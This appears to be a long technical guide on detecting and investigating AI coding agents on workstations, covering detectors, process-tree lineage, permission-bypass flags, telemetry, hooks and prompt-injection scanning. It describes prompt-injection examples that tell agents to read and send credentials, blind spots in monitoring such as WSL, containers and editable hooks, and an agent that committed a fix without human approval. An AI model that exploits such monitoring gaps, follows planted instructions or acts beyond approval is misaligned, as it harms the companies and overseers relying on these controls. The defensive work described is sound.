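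Canale and Soulis call the argument trivial. It shows only that no detector can separate two programs that are identical in the features it measures, so how much it matters depends on how often real programs come close to that. Real build tools differ from agents in timing and volume. Language models also send their answers in small pieces, and an agent's next command tends to follow the end of an answer. A more sophisticated behavioural detector could use these patterns to tell the two apart.

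The model service a program contacts doesn't show whether the program is an agent, because a chat program can contact the same service without running commands. Canale and Soulis's main rule therefore flags a process as a probable agent if it contacts a model service and also has a shell or interpreter among its children or grandchildren.

An agent can have the same β and ι whether it is doing its job or an attacker's. Telling the two cases apart requires other evidence, most importantly what someone asked the agent to do.

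### The test on one workstation

Canale and Soulis tested the idea with Agent Detector, their open-source scanner for Windows, on the first author's own laptop. They used three groups of programs:

- **12 synthetic agents.** These were scripts, not real agents. Most kept a connection open to a real model service, polled it every five seconds with an invalid key, and sent a harmless command to a shell each time.
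- **3 AI components.** These were a program that loads a local model, an MCP server running alone, and a client that calls a model but has no tools. None of them is an agent by itself.
- **9 benign workloads.** Three were twins of the synthetic agents that contacted ordinary web services instead of models. Five were everyday developer tasks, such as `npm install` and a Go build. The last was a loop of `git` commands that had inherited a setting with the address of a model service.

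Each program ran for about half a minute, and the researchers ran the whole set five times. They compared Agent Detector with three simpler detectors. In the table, a program counts as flagged if the detector flagged it in most of the five runs.

| Detector | What it looks for | Agents found (of 12) | Benign workloads flagged (of 9) | AI components flagged (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name list | The file name of a known agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
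| Narrow behavioural rule | An interpreter with an encrypted web connection and a shell below it | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Broad behavioural rule | Any process with an encrypted web connection and a shell below it | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | Behaviour combined with the identity of the software and the remote service | 12 | 0 | 3 |

The name list found nothing because none of the synthetic agents was a known product. It did find the real agents on the laptop.

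Both behavioural rules flagged `npm install` as well as the three twins. They missed an agent that used a model on the same machine, because it had no outside connection, and one that controlled a browser without starting a shell. The broad rule also flagged several programs already running on the laptop. Claude Code was a correct match, but the others included VS Code and Explorer, the program that draws the Windows desktop. Both keep web connections open and start shells, so a company that deployed this rule would get an alert from nearly every developer's machine.

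Agent Detector's perfect score has several caveats, most of which the authors acknowledge. Most importantly, they changed the detector after seeing its results on these same programs. Version 0.3.0 wrongly flagged the `git` loop because it treated any process with a model address in its settings as connected to a model. The next version fixed that but missed all four agents whose providers share network addresses with other websites, because it looked up Windows' stored network names incorrectly. Version 0.3.2 corrected the lookup.

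According to the paper, these five programs no longer test how the detector would do on unfamiliar cases. Without them, 8 agents and 8 benign workloads remain, and Agent Detector still classified all of them correctly in most runs. That is encouraging, but the same researchers wrote the detector, the agents and the twins, and a test of 16 programs on one laptop can't show what error rate a company would see.

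The detector also found two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs. With administrator rights, it missed one of those two every time, for a total of 11 out of 12. The authors don't rank the detectors because the statistical uncertainty is too large. Their 95% confidence interval for the share of agents found is 74% to 100% for Agent Detector and 52% to 98% for the broad rule.

The comparison of the two kinds of error is more reliable than the scores. Tuning would not have stopped the two behavioural rules from flagging the twins. The bench can't measure how many twins a normal developer's machine runs in a day, which determines whether a behavioural rule is annoying or useless.

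### What the scanner could not see

Agent Detector normally scans once an hour, and each scan takes about 0.15 seconds. In the test, it scanned each agent within seconds of the agent starting, when agents are easiest to detect.

Windows lists connections by numerical address, so the detector looks for the matching name in the DNS cache, where Windows briefly stores the names that programs have looked up and the addresses they received. The address alone often can't identify a model provider, because many providers use content-delivery networks, which serve many unrelated websites from the same addresses. Each stored record expires after a set time, and an agent that keeps its connection open doesn't need to look the name up again, so the name can disappear from the cache while the connection is still open.

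Canale and Soulis measured how long this takes. In each of three trials, they ran one agent for each of four such providers, kept its connection open for six minutes and scanned every 15 seconds. Every agent stayed connected to the end, but the detector could not name any of their providers after 295 seconds. OpenAI's records last at most a minute, and the detector recognised the OpenAI connection for 55 seconds in one trial, ten seconds in another and not at all in the third. An hourly scan would usually miss an agent like this.

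Anthropic is easier to recognise because it publishes a range of IP addresses that only its service uses. A connection to that range identifies the service even if the DNS record is gone.

The second problem is timing. Real agents often sit idle between requests, so the researchers built a test agent that called Anthropic's service every ten seconds and closed the connection after five. They scanned it 40 times at random moments and detected it in 15 scans, a rate of 0.38. The connection was open during only 18 scans, so the detector found the agent almost every time it could have. The 0.38 rate mostly reflects how much of the time this agent was connected, which could be much more or much less for a real agent.

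The third problem is that the detector could not detect an agent inside WSL 2, the Windows feature that runs a Linux system in a small virtual machine. Windows' own lists of processes and connections don't include those inside the virtual machine. Anthropic's setup documentation offers WSL as one of the normal ways to run Claude Code on Windows, so a security team can't tell from a lack of findings whether a developer who works in WSL uses an agent.

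The detector also missed an agent that ran for only five seconds and another that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary whose address was written into the script.

EDR software that records events continuously should do better on the first two problems. Canale and Soulis suggest a rule that detects when a process looks up a model provider's domain name and then starts a shell. The rule would not depend on the DNS cache and could catch short-lived agents, but they did not test it. It would not help with WSL 2, where they say the controls have to sit in the virtual machine layer or on the network.

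### What a fleet inventory adds

The analyst can also compare the process in the alert with a fleet inventory, a central list of the known agents on all of the company's machines.

Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint, a widely used EDR product, builds such a list. Shteinberg (2026), in *The next frontier in endpoint security*, announced in June that it could recognise more than 20 types of agent on Windows and macOS. Microsoft's documentation for the feature, which was then still a preview, lists what it records for each agent:

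- the agent's name, version and related process
- the device and the user
- when Defender first saw it and last updated the entry
- its integrity level, which is Windows' measure of how much a process may change
- a trust indicator, and whether the agent approves its own actions
- any MCP servers configured for it

The date the program was first seen on the machine is probably the most useful of these for a single alert. If Claude Code has been there for six months, a fake installer is a less likely explanation. If it first appeared four minutes before somebody read the cloud credentials, the analyst should find out how it got there. The list of MCP servers helps explain child processes that would otherwise look strange, and the approval setting shows whether a person probably approved each command.

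A team can also use an inventory to search the whole company. After the Cursor incident, for instance, a team would need the extension's version and install date to find every affected machine. Shteinberg suggests searching the machines of people with access to production systems for agents that approve their own actions, and setting up an alert for new cases.

The entries don't distinguish between sessions, however. Microsoft defines an agent as a combination of a user, a device and an agent type, so a developer who runs Claude Code in 15 project folders has one entry. That entry cannot show which session read the credentials. If malware started the developer's own copy of the agent, as in the Nx attack, the entry would look the same.

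Defender may report no agents on a machine because it doesn't cover that machine or the agents on it. Discovery works only on devices that are enrolled in Defender, have the right licence and use Microsoft's antivirus as the active one. The announcement includes macOS, but Microsoft's documentation of supported agents mentions only Windows endpoints, so a company with Macs should check whether they are covered. Defender also looks for a fixed list of products. Canale and Soulis point out that this leaves out home-made agents, which may be just a short script run by Python. In their comparison, Claude Code left every kind of trace they looked for, from its install path to its history folder, while a home-made agent left only a connection and a shell.

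Lists of products go stale quickly. Canale and Soulis's catalogue had 39 tools and 184 entries for model services, and they found errors in it while still writing their paper. It lacked one of Anthropic's address ranges. It also treated the folder `~/.copilot` as a sign of GitHub's command-line agent, but VS Code had started using the same folder, so the detector reported traces of an agent that wasn't installed. They conclude that such a catalogue needs the same constant maintenance as antivirus signatures.

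The word "active" can also mislead. With administrator rights, Agent Detector found two background services on the laptop, one from the Claude desktop application and one from the Codex application, that run whether or not anyone is using the agent. Counting them as active use would overstate how much a developer relies on these tools, and could lead an analyst to conclude wrongly that an agent was at work when the credentials were read.

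Recording installations as they happen can keep an inventory more current. Hernández and Lo Prete wrote a rule that fires when a package manager, download tool or installer script starts a process that matches the installation of a known agent. A company that allows no agents can treat each alert as a violation, and a company that allows them can use the alerts to update its list. The rule depends on recognising the product, so a home-made script would not trigger it. The fake installers that Push Security found might not either, since they never installed an agent.

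## Reading the process tree

Even if the `claude` process in the alert is genuine, the analyst still doesn't know who opened the session in which the shell read the cloud credentials, or what else happened in that session. The analyst can learn much of this from the process tree by reading beyond the two or three processes that an alert usually shows.

### Up, down and sideways

The analyst starts at the process that raised the alert and follows its parents up to whatever opened the session. That is usually a terminal window, an editor or a desktop application, but it can also be an install script, a scheduled job or a remote login.

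An analyst can easily stop too early when tracing a process's ancestors. In one Windows case from Sophos, PowerShell was decrypting a browser's saved credentials, which looked like theft. Its parent was `node.exe`, which by itself showed only that a JavaScript program was trying to get browser secrets. Further up were `browse.exe`, bash and finally Claude Code, which had started the chain through GStack, an add-on that lets agents operate a browser. Sophos judged the activity almost certainly benign. Stopping at the agent can be just as misleading, because in the Nx attack the important process was the install script above it.

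A process sometimes has two agents among its ancestors. According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, an interactive `claude` started from inside another Claude Code session does not appear in Claude Code's session list or its history of sessions to resume. The process tree may be the easiest place to find such a session.

From the top of the session, the analyst follows every branch back down, because one shell may have only read the credentials while another packed them into an archive four seconds later. These shells exit so quickly that a list of running processes is little help, and the analyst needs the launch events that the EDR saved.

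The model did not necessarily choose every command that appears under the agent in the process tree. Claude Code also starts MCP servers, commands that fill in its status line, and hooks, which are scripts that the developer or the company has set to run at fixed points in the agent's loop. A developer can also run a shell command from Claude Code by starting it with an exclamation mark. The tree therefore shows that a command came through the agent's session, but an analyst needs the session record to find out who asked for it.

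Finally, the analyst compares the files each process opened and the addresses it contacted across branches, since a theft may be spread over several of them. If one shell copies the credentials to a temporary file and another uploads that file, the process tree links the two shells only through the agent, but the file links them directly. The agent's own process needs the same check, since some tool calls don't start a child process.

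### Who opened the browser

Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, told VentureBeat (2026) at the RSA Conference in March that an agent running a user's browser looks the same as the user running it. VentureBeat adds that this is true in most default logging configurations. Walking up the process tree separates the two, because one Chrome process came from the desktop and the other from the user's Claude Cowork or ChatGPT application. Zaitsev concludes that an agent controls the second one.

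The process tree works well for identifying a browser that an agent opens for its own use. But it records what launched a program, which may not be what is controlling it. Claude in Chrome, for example, lets Anthropic's model act through an extension in the developer's own browser. The tree would correctly show that a person opened Chrome from the desktop, even while the model was clicking links. Conversely, the developer may be controlling a browser that the ChatGPT application opened, for example after clicking a link in an answer.

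On macOS, an application's parent process often doesn't show whether the user or an agent opened it. A browser opened from the Dock and one opened by an agent's `open` command can both have `launchd`, the system's first process, as their parent, because the system handles the launch in both cases. The analyst then has to look for the `open` command in the agent's branch of the process tree just before the browser started.

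Zaitsev draws a much broader conclusion from lineage. In a second article by VentureBeat (2026), he calls observing what agents do "a structured, solvable problem" and says judging their intent is not. TechSpective's *The Agentic Threat Surface Already Has A Defense* (2026) quotes him saying that EDR already tracks "the lineage of behaviors". He has a commercial interest in this view, since his company announced a product that week that traces an agent's suspicious behaviour back to the process that started it, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike targets AI security gap with Falcon platform expansion at RSAC Conference* (2026).

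I think he is right about blocking. A company can stop an upload to an unknown server without knowing why the agent attempted it. But an analyst can't rely on process lineage to tell whether an agent was hijacked, because a hijacked agent can leave the same tree as one doing its job.

### The fields to record

The analyst should save the fields below for each process between the alert and the top of the session. An EDR product collects most of them. The table shows where each field comes from on each system, in case the product leaves one out.

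| Field | Windows | macOS | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process and parent identifiers | Security event 4688, if the company has turned on process auditing, or event 1 from Microsoft's free Sysmon tool | Apple's Endpoint Security interface, which gives the current and the original parent | Audit records of `execve`, or a sensor in the kernel |
| Start time and a unique identifier | Sysmon's process GUID | The audit token, which combines the process number with a version number | The process number together with its start time and the machine's boot |
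| Command line | Sysmon, or event 4688 with an extra policy setting | The arguments in the launch event | The arguments in the audit record |
| Terminal | No exact equivalent; look for a terminal program among the ancestors | The `tty` field | The `tty` field |
| Login session | The logon ID, which leads to the logon event and its type | The audit session number in the audit token | The login account and session number in the audit record |
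| Signer | The EDR's own signature check; Sysmon's launch event has only the file's hash | The team and signing identifiers in the launch event | Usually none, so use the hash and the package record |

Hernández and Lo Prete captured their Linux sessions with eBPF, which lets a monitoring tool run small programs inside the kernel. They recommend monitoring from the kernel because a sensor there can observe the ancestry of every process and, unlike the agent's own logs, works independently of the agent.

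If the terminal field shows that a shell has a terminal, a person is often typing into it, but software can also create terminals. Claude Code does this for shell commands that a developer sends to its background service.

The login session shows whether the activity began at the keyboard or over the network. In Zaitsev's example, an intruder who has taken over Louis's desktop remotely can also launch Chrome from it. The process tree would look the same as if Louis had launched it, so the logon event would be the better clue.

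### What launch options show

The command line of the agent itself often reveals how closely anyone was supervising it. Claude Code has several permission modes, which determine what it may do without asking. These are the options an analyst is most likely to see:

| On the command line | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `claude` with no mode option | Nothing about approvals | Whether a classifier, a person or nobody reviewed the actions |
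| `--permission-mode default` | The developer asked for a session that stops for approval before most actions | Whether the developer changed the mode later |
| `--dangerously-skip-permissions` or `--permission-mode bypassPermissions` | Somebody asked for a session without approval prompts | Who asked, and whether the mode changed later |
| `--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions` | The developer could switch the prompts off during the session | Whether the developer did so |
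| `-p` | Claude Code ran a request without an interactive window | Who or what supplied the request |

The first row is easy to misread. According to Anthropic, auto mode, in which the classifier reviews actions, has been the default for all interactive terminal and VS Code sessions since version 2.1.283, unless a setting or the organisation's configuration overrides this. A settings file in the home folder can also turn off the prompts for every session, with nothing on the command line. A developer can also change the mode with a keystroke, which starts no new process, so the launch record describes only the start of the session.

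Elastic counts the fourth option among those that bypass permissions. According to Anthropic, it only adds the bypass mode to the ones the developer can select. Claude Code normally blocks edits in plan mode until the developer approves a plan, and the option's one immediate effect is that Claude Code doesn't enforce this block in an interactive terminal session.

Codex and Gemini CLI have similar options, and all three vendors intend them for automation in trusted environments, according to Hernández and Lo Prete. One of their detection rules looks for these options when an agent starts, so the alert arrives before the agent has run any command and a team has a chance to step in.

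But an alert like that shows that somebody reduced supervision, which developers have ordinary reasons to do. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the original prompts appeared for every file write and shell command, so nobody could start a large task and walk away. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists the command with `--dangerously-skip-permissions` as the suggested setup for unattended work inside a container. Sophos found the same option on a `claude.exe` whose child processes closed browsers, ran a Python script that read browser data, and listed the passwords stored in Windows. Sophos said this would be enough to get an analyst on a call, but did not describe it as malicious.

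Approval prompts are also weaker evidence of supervision than they seem. Anthropic found that users accept 93% of them. A developer who approved thirty commands in an afternoon probably did not examine the last one closely.

The option still matters to the investigation because, if the agent read a hidden instruction, neither a person nor the classifier checked the resulting commands before they ran. Anthropic warns that bypass mode offers no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions. Some limits remain, such as rules that forbid particular commands, so the analyst should check which of them applied.

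The option's source matters more than its presence. Hernández and Lo Prete point out that anyone who can influence how an agent starts can add it, for instance by altering a shell alias. The analyst should therefore compare the recorded command with what the developer remembers typing, and check the shell's startup files if the two differ. Claude Code also shows a warning the first time somebody opens an interactive session in this mode, and saves the acceptance in the user's settings file. A saved acceptance suggests that somebody once saw the warning on that account, but a missing one shows little because runs with `-p` display no warning.

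An agent that starts a second agent with approvals off needs an explanation, because the auto mode classifier blocks this by default. Either the developer explicitly approved it or the first agent was running in a different mode.

### An editor with two kinds of shell

Developers often run both their own terminal and an agent inside one editor. In this invented example on a Mac, the editor is VS Code with the Claude Code extension. A real tree would have several of the editor's helper processes in between.

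```
code                               opened from the desktop, 09:02
├─ zsh       terminal ttys004      open since 09:05
│  ├─ git pull                     10:14:02
│  └─ aws s3 ls                    10:14:31
└─ claude    no terminal           started by the extension, 09:40
   ├─ zsh    no terminal           10:14:28
   │  └─ npm test
   └─ zsh    no terminal           10:14:33
      └─ cat ~/.aws/credentials
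```

The parent processes show that the developer typed the `git` and `aws` commands into a terminal that had been open for over an hour, while Claude Code started a separate shell for each of the `npm` and `cat` commands. A log sorted by time would show only one account, under one editor, updating code, running tests, listing cloud storage and then printing the cloud keys, which could easily be one person at work.

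The sideways check shows that the developer's `aws` command reads the same credentials file, because it needs the keys to log in. The file log therefore contains two reads two seconds apart, and only the process identifiers show which one belongs to the agent.

Environment variables, the named settings a process normally passes to its children, help confirm this. Claude Code sets `CLAUDECODE` in the processes it starts, but editor extensions also set it in the developer's own terminal, so all three shells in this example could have it. Since version 2.1.172, Claude Code has also set `CLAUDE_CODE_CHILD_SESSION` in the shells it starts. Anthropic says editor extensions do not set this variable, so it should be present in both of the agent's shells and absent from the developer's terminal.

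An environment variable is supporting evidence, since any program can set one. It may also be hard to get, because the agent's shells have exited by the time anyone looks and many products don't record the environment. MCP servers don't receive the second variable, so its absence doesn't show that they are legitimate.

If the developer instead starts `claude` by typing its name into the terminal, the agent's branch appears under the developer's shell, and the boundary is the `claude` process, not the terminal. An editor with a built-in agent may have no separate agent process to mark the boundary. In that case, the analyst has to rely on how each shell started, how long it lasted and what the editor's own history contains.

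### Where the tree breaks

Ordinary use of Claude Code can break the chain of parent processes leading back to a terminal. When a developer types `/bg`, the current conversation moves to the background, where, according to Anthropic, a separate supervisor process runs it even after the terminal closes. Tracing the session's parent processes then leads to the supervisor and perhaps not to a terminal, so the session can look like a program that someone detached to hide it. The supervisor also runs sessions from different projects, so its own origin is weak evidence about any one of them.

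Each background session has a short ID, which is also the name of its folder under `~/.claude/jobs/`. The session's `CLAUDE_JOB_DIR` environment variable points to that folder, and the command `claude agents --json --all` lists the sessions, including completed ones. The analyst can use the ID to match a process to a conversation. The conversation can outlast the process, because the supervisor stops a session that has been idle and unattended for about an hour and starts a new process when the developer replies.

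The same supervisor can run a plain shell command with no model involved. The command's entry and output disappear about five minutes after it ends, and Claude Code never writes the output to disk. For an older alert, the EDR's launch record may be the only remaining trace.

Scheduled jobs and services have a similar gap. Regardless of who created the job, its parent is `launchd` on macOS, usually `systemd` or `cron` on Linux, and the Task Scheduler service on Windows. Elastic, for instance, saw a tunnelling program first under a shell and later under `launchd`. To trace the job's origin, the analyst finds out when its definition appeared and which process wrote or registered it, then walks up the tree from that process. Windows can log the creation of a scheduled task and the account responsible. On Linux, the process's control group, a label that the kernel uses to manage related processes,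 often contains the name of the service.

A parent may also exit before its child. If an agent leaves a development server running and then closes, Linux and macOS assign the server a new parent, often the system's first process. Apple's interface keeps the original parent's process ID, but on Linux the analyst needs the event recorded at launch, because the running process no longer shows what started it.

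Operating systems reuse process identifiers, so the old parent number that Windows keeps may later belong to another program. Agents use up identifiers quickly. If each launch took a new number, the pace that Hernández and Lo Prete recorded would exhaust Linux's traditional range of 32,768 in about an hour and a half, although many current systems allow far more. After reuse, a tree built from numbers alone can attach a shell to an innocent program that received its parent's old identifier. Comparing start times reveals the error, since a parent cannot start after its child. Using the unique identifiers in the table avoids it.

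Containers, which package a program with its own files and process list, hide the connection between a command and the processes it starts. When a developer types `docker run` in a terminal, a background service creates the container, so the processes inside do not descend from that terminal. On Linux, a sensor on the host can see these processes because containers share the host's kernel. An investigator can use the container's ID, which often appears in the processes' control group, to find the container service's log and the command that created the container. On Windows and macOS, Linux containers normally run in a virtual machine. As with WSL 2, a sensor on the host cannot see the processes inside, so the evidence has to come from a sensor in the virtual machine or from network records.

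The container's settings also list the host folders it could reach. If the developer's `.aws` folder was not among them, an agent inside could not have read the keys through an ordinary shared folder, and the analyst can look for another route. These settings matter especially for agents because Anthropic recommends bypass mode only for isolated environments, so the least supervised agents should be running where the host's EDR has the least visibility.

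A remote session splits one activity into two trees. If an agent on a laptop runs a command on a server over SSH, the laptop's tree ends at the SSH client and the server's begins at the SSH service. The analyst can join them by matching the time, the account, and the network addresses and ports at both ends. The server usually passes these addresses and ports to the remote shell in the `SSH_CONNECTION` environment variable, though network equipment in between may have changed them.

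Developers can also steer a local agent from elsewhere. Claude Code's Remote Control feature connects a session on the machine to Anthropic's website, so the developer may be sending requests from a phone while nobody is at the keyboard. While connected, the agent's shells receive the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_BRIDGE_SESSION_ID`. Its value matches the session's address on the website, so the analyst can use it to identify the conversation.

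Lineage also doesn't show work that agents hand to each other in messages. VentureBeat's second article describes a group of 100 agents at a large company that coordinated through Slack. One agent found a defect, and another, agent 12, committed a fix without human approval. The team noticed only afterwards. Agent 12's process tree would lead to whatever started agent 12, not to the agent that asked for the fix. VentureBeat found no product that follows such a chain, so an analyst has to reconstruct it from the messages, the time of the commit and the account that made it.

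## Finding out what the agent was asked to do

In the VS Code example, the process tree shows that Claude Code printed the cloud keys at 10:14:33, but not why. No log records a purpose directly, so the analyst has to work it out from four things:

- what the developer typed, including later messages in the same session
- what the agent read, such as files, web pages, command output and replies from MCP servers
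- which tool calls the model requested
- which processes, file accesses and connections followed

Suppose the developer had typed "fix the failing upload test" at 10:13. Claude Code started `npm test` at 10:14:28 and read the credentials five seconds later. The request explains the test run but not the credentials read, so the analyst needs to see the test output the model received in between. If it was an ordinary "access denied" error, the model probably decided by itself to look at the keys, and the analyst has to consider overreach. If it contained an instruction for AI tools to print the credentials file, somebody planted it and the agent was probably hijacked.

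The evidence can come from several places, and different people could have changed each one.

| Source | What it holds | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Session record on the machine | Prompts, tool calls and their results | The developer, the agent, or any other program running under the same account |
| Exported telemetry | An event for each prompt, model request and tool call, often without the text | Before export, whoever controls the agent's settings; afterwards, whoever runs the server that receives it |
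| Hooks | Prompts, tool calls and results, as the agent passes them on | Whoever can edit the hook's settings or its script |
| Kernel-level tracing | Processes, files and connections, and with some tools the model traffic too | Somebody with administrator rights |

Two sources that agree are more convincing than one only if no single fault or person could have affected both. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, makes this point about monitoring agents in general. A session file and a telemetry event both come from the agent program, so a bug or a changed setting there can affect both. The EDR's record of a process launch comes from a separate sensor, so it is a better check on either of them.

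### Session records on the machine

The session record is usually the best place to start because it holds the actual text of the prompts. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) name VS Code's Copilot agent, Codex, Claude Code and Cursor as tools that save session logs and offer hooks. They warn that the logs differ between vendors, are incomplete and change format without notice. A script that extracts prompts today may miss some after an update.

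Khan and K S, who work at Intel, examined transcripts of 45 real Copilot sessions containing 20,577 tool executions, all from one workstation between April and October 2026. Two of their findings affect how an analyst should read such transcripts.

A request in the record doesn't prove that the action happened. Of 3,548 requests to edit a file, 40 (about one in 90) failed or never completed. For the credentials alert, this means checking whether the `cat` command returned the keys or an error.

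Sessions can also be long. Nineteen of the 45 lasted more than a day, and the longest ran for about 43 days. Six transcripts were larger than 2 MiB and held 48.1% of all the data. A tool that loads only the last day, or only part of a large file, can therefore miss the request that started the work.

The analyst should copy the record before doing anything else, because the developer's account can change or delete it.

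### Exported telemetry

Claude Code and Codex can send event records to a central server, the collector, using an open standard called OpenTelemetry. Once an event has left the machine, a program running under the developer's account can no longer edit that copy. But the export is off by default in both products, so a company has to set it up before an incident.

One master setting switches on telemetry in Claude Code, and metrics and events each need their own exporter, according to the monitoring company SigNoz. Anthropic lists three kinds of data. Metrics count things like tokens, sessions and tool decisions. Log events are structured records of each prompt, model request, error and tool result. Traces, still in beta, record each interaction, model request, tool call and hook as a timed step.

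The log events are the most useful for a single alert. Last9's *Claude Code* explains that all events from one request share an identifier, `prompt.id`, and that the tool result event can include the shell command. An analyst who has the command and its time from the EDR can look for the matching event and use its identifier to list everything else Claude Code did in response to the same prompt. The prompt event may show only the prompt's length and who sent it.

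Telemetry can also help establish whether the user approved an action. For Cowork, its agent for general office work, Anthropic records whether the user approved or rejected each action, or whether existing permissions let it start automatically. However, the collector that an administrator enters for Cowork receives only Cowork sessions. Anthropic notes that Claude Code doesn't export there from the terminal or the desktop application's Code tab, so a company could easily think it was monitoring Claude Code when it wasn't.

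Codex has a similar set of events. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry*, describes how to switch the export on in Codex's configuration file. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Observability*, lists what it then produces:

- the start of each conversation, with its approval policy, sandbox settings and connected MCP servers
- each prompt, with only its length unless somebody turns on the text
- each permission decision, with its verdict and what made the decision

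In April 2026, Codex sent no telemetry when another program used it as an MCP server. A company that runs Codex this way needs another source of data on those sessions.

Missing telemetry is hard to interpret because several people can influence it. A repository's settings files can't turn on Claude Code's export or choose where it goes, but they can switch off a signal unless the company's managed settings, or the way the developer started Claude Code, prevent this. A company imposes managed settings on its developers' copies of Claude Code. Before version 2.1.217, according to Anthropic, a developer's own settings could send one signal to a different collector even if the company had chosen one. Until version 2.1.251, a developer could still redirect the logs and traces of one beta feature.

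Brömme suggests that when an expected event is missing, the analyst should first check whether the source was running, covered that kind of event and had no known interruption at the time. If any of these is unclear, the result is "unknown". Even if the source was working properly, Brömme would record the event as "unobserved", which is a weaker claim than saying it didn't happen.

### Hooks and Microsoft Defender

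Telemetry reports what the agent did, usually too late to prevent it. A hook can act earlier because the agent waits for it before continuing. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* gives an example in which a Python script checks each shell command before Codex runs it.

In that example the script is inside the project, so anyone who can change the project, possibly including the agent, can weaken the check. Codex loads a project's own hooks only if the developer has marked the project as trusted, but it loads hooks in the user's settings regardless. An analyst who relies on a hook's log should therefore find out where the hook was defined and whether its script changed recently.

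Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint uses hooks to look for prompt injection at three points in the agent's loop. In Microsoft's example, an agent fetches a project's documentation to answer a question, and the page contains hidden instructions to read a local file of secrets and send it to an outside address.

1. **The prompt.** Defender scans what the developer submitted. In this case it's a harmless question.
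2. **Before a tool call.** Defender scans the request to fetch the page, which is also harmless.
3. **After the tool call.** Defender scans the page that came back. This is where it should find the hidden instruction and stop the agent from acting on it.

If the third scan missed the text, the agent would next try to read the secrets file, and Defender would scan that tool call before it ran. Where the alert occurs helps show where the text came from. An alert on a tool's response suggests outside content, while an alert on a prompt leaves open who submitted it.

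Defender uses these hooks to run quick scans at specific moments, not to monitor the agent continuously. If the agent runs a build script, the hooks capture the command that started the script and its output at the end, but the analyst needs the EDR's records to see what the script did in between.

Defender's response to a detection depends on its mode. In block mode, it stops the action, notifies the developer and raises an alert with a severity from Low to Critical. In audit mode, it raises an alert but lets the action continue. Microsoft gives every audit alert the severity "Informational" so that teams can review detections without treating them as active threats. Investigators can easily misread that label, because an Informational alert from audit mode may describe an injection that the agent went on to follow, whereas a Critical alert from block mode describes one that Defender stopped.

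Microsoft recommends running audit mode on a few devices for one to two weeks, reporting false alarms, and blocking only once the alerts have proved accurate. Its setup guide gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so a company also relies on this trial to learn how well the feature works on its own code.

Microsoft released the feature as a public preview in June 2026, starting with Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. In November, Microsoft's *defender news* (2026) described it as generally available on Windows, with an asterisk, and added OpenClaw and the chat mode of ChatGPT's desktop application to the examples of supported agents. Alerts now include details of the agent and the session.

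Some of these agents have no suitable hooks, but Defender can instead inspect the traffic between them and their model services, according to Appel's guide for administrators. This doesn't work if the agent accepts only its own provider's certificate or uses the newer web protocol HTTP/3. In the guide, the ready-made profile in Microsoft's device-management service turns on only the hooks, and network inspection needs a script. Appel's lists of supported agents include neither Codex nor Cursor, so a company that uses either should check Microsoft's current list before treating a lack of alerts as reassuring.

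### System records without the request

Without a session record or telemetry, an analyst may have only detailed system events. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such events distinguish a manipulated agent from one doing its job. It studied changes to the memory, instruction and configuration files that steer an agent's later behaviour. Agents often have good reason to update these files, so a malicious change can look like a normal one.

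The researchers ran a lightweight agent on Linux and recorded it with five monitoring tools at once. They had 60 clean runs for measuring false alarms, covering coding, research, system administration and general assistance. In 32 of these the agent updated its own files, and in 28 it didn't. They also had 55 manipulated runs. In 35, the agent had followed planted content, and in the other 20 the researchers made the harmful change directly under the agent's account. These are the results for six of the nine detectors:

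| Detector | What it uses | Manipulated runs flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | File snapshots from before and after | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Fixed rules about system events | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | A graph of processes and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| Statistical model for each kind of work | Size and timing of file changes | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
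| Decision tree | File changes and related features | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

STIDE caught every manipulated run but also flagged nearly every clean one. AIDE raised false alarms on exactly the 32 clean runs in which the agent had updated its own files, so it was detecting changes regardless of their cause. The last two detectors raised fewer false alarms but could evaluate only 23 of the 55 manipulated runs, so the decision tree caught 15 of the 55, or 27%. UNICORN's totals are smaller because the researchers left out runs that it couldn't evaluate.

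Chen and colleagues then compared 21 manipulated runs with 21 clean runs of the same tasks. The system records correctly showed which file had changed and that the agent had written it in all 42 runs, so lineage couldn't be used to distinguish the manipulated runs from the clean ones.

The numbers may not apply to other setups. The 60 clean runs came from only 20 scenarios, each run three times, and the agent was a small implementation written for experiments. The study also didn't test credential theft, where an unusual destination might give the attacker away. The researchers expect the basic problem to appear on Windows and macOS, but with different error rates. They suggest giving detectors information that theirs lacked, such as the agent's current task and whether it was supposed to be updating its files then.

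### Joining the request to the system events

AgentSight, the monitoring tool that Zheng, Yu and colleagues built, adds the missing request. It works in four steps:

1. **Read the model traffic.** AgentSight attaches probes to the functions in encryption libraries, such as OpenSSL, that programs use to send and receive protected data. The probes copy prompts before encryption and replies after decryption. AgentSight also reassembles replies that arrive in pieces.
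2. **Record system events.** Other probes in the kernel record when a process starts, opens a file or makes a connection. A filter passes on only the events of the agent and its descendants.
3. **Join the two.** AgentSight links a model's reply to the events that followed, using three signals. Lineage shows whether the process descends from the agent. Timing shows whether the event came soon after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. Argument matching shows whether a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system event.
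4. **Ask a second model.** AgentSight gives the joined record to another language model, with instructions to act as a security analyst. That model returns a written explanation and a confidence score.

In the credentials example, the model's reply would contain `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, and milliseconds later a descendant process of the agent would run that command and open that file, so all three signals would match.

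Each signal fails in some ordinary situations. A command falls outside the time window if the developer takes ten seconds to approve it. A test suite may open hundreds of files whose names don't appear in the model's reply. Lineage breaks when a background service does the work, as with containers. The first step is also limited, because an agent with different encryption code built into its program would need a different probe.

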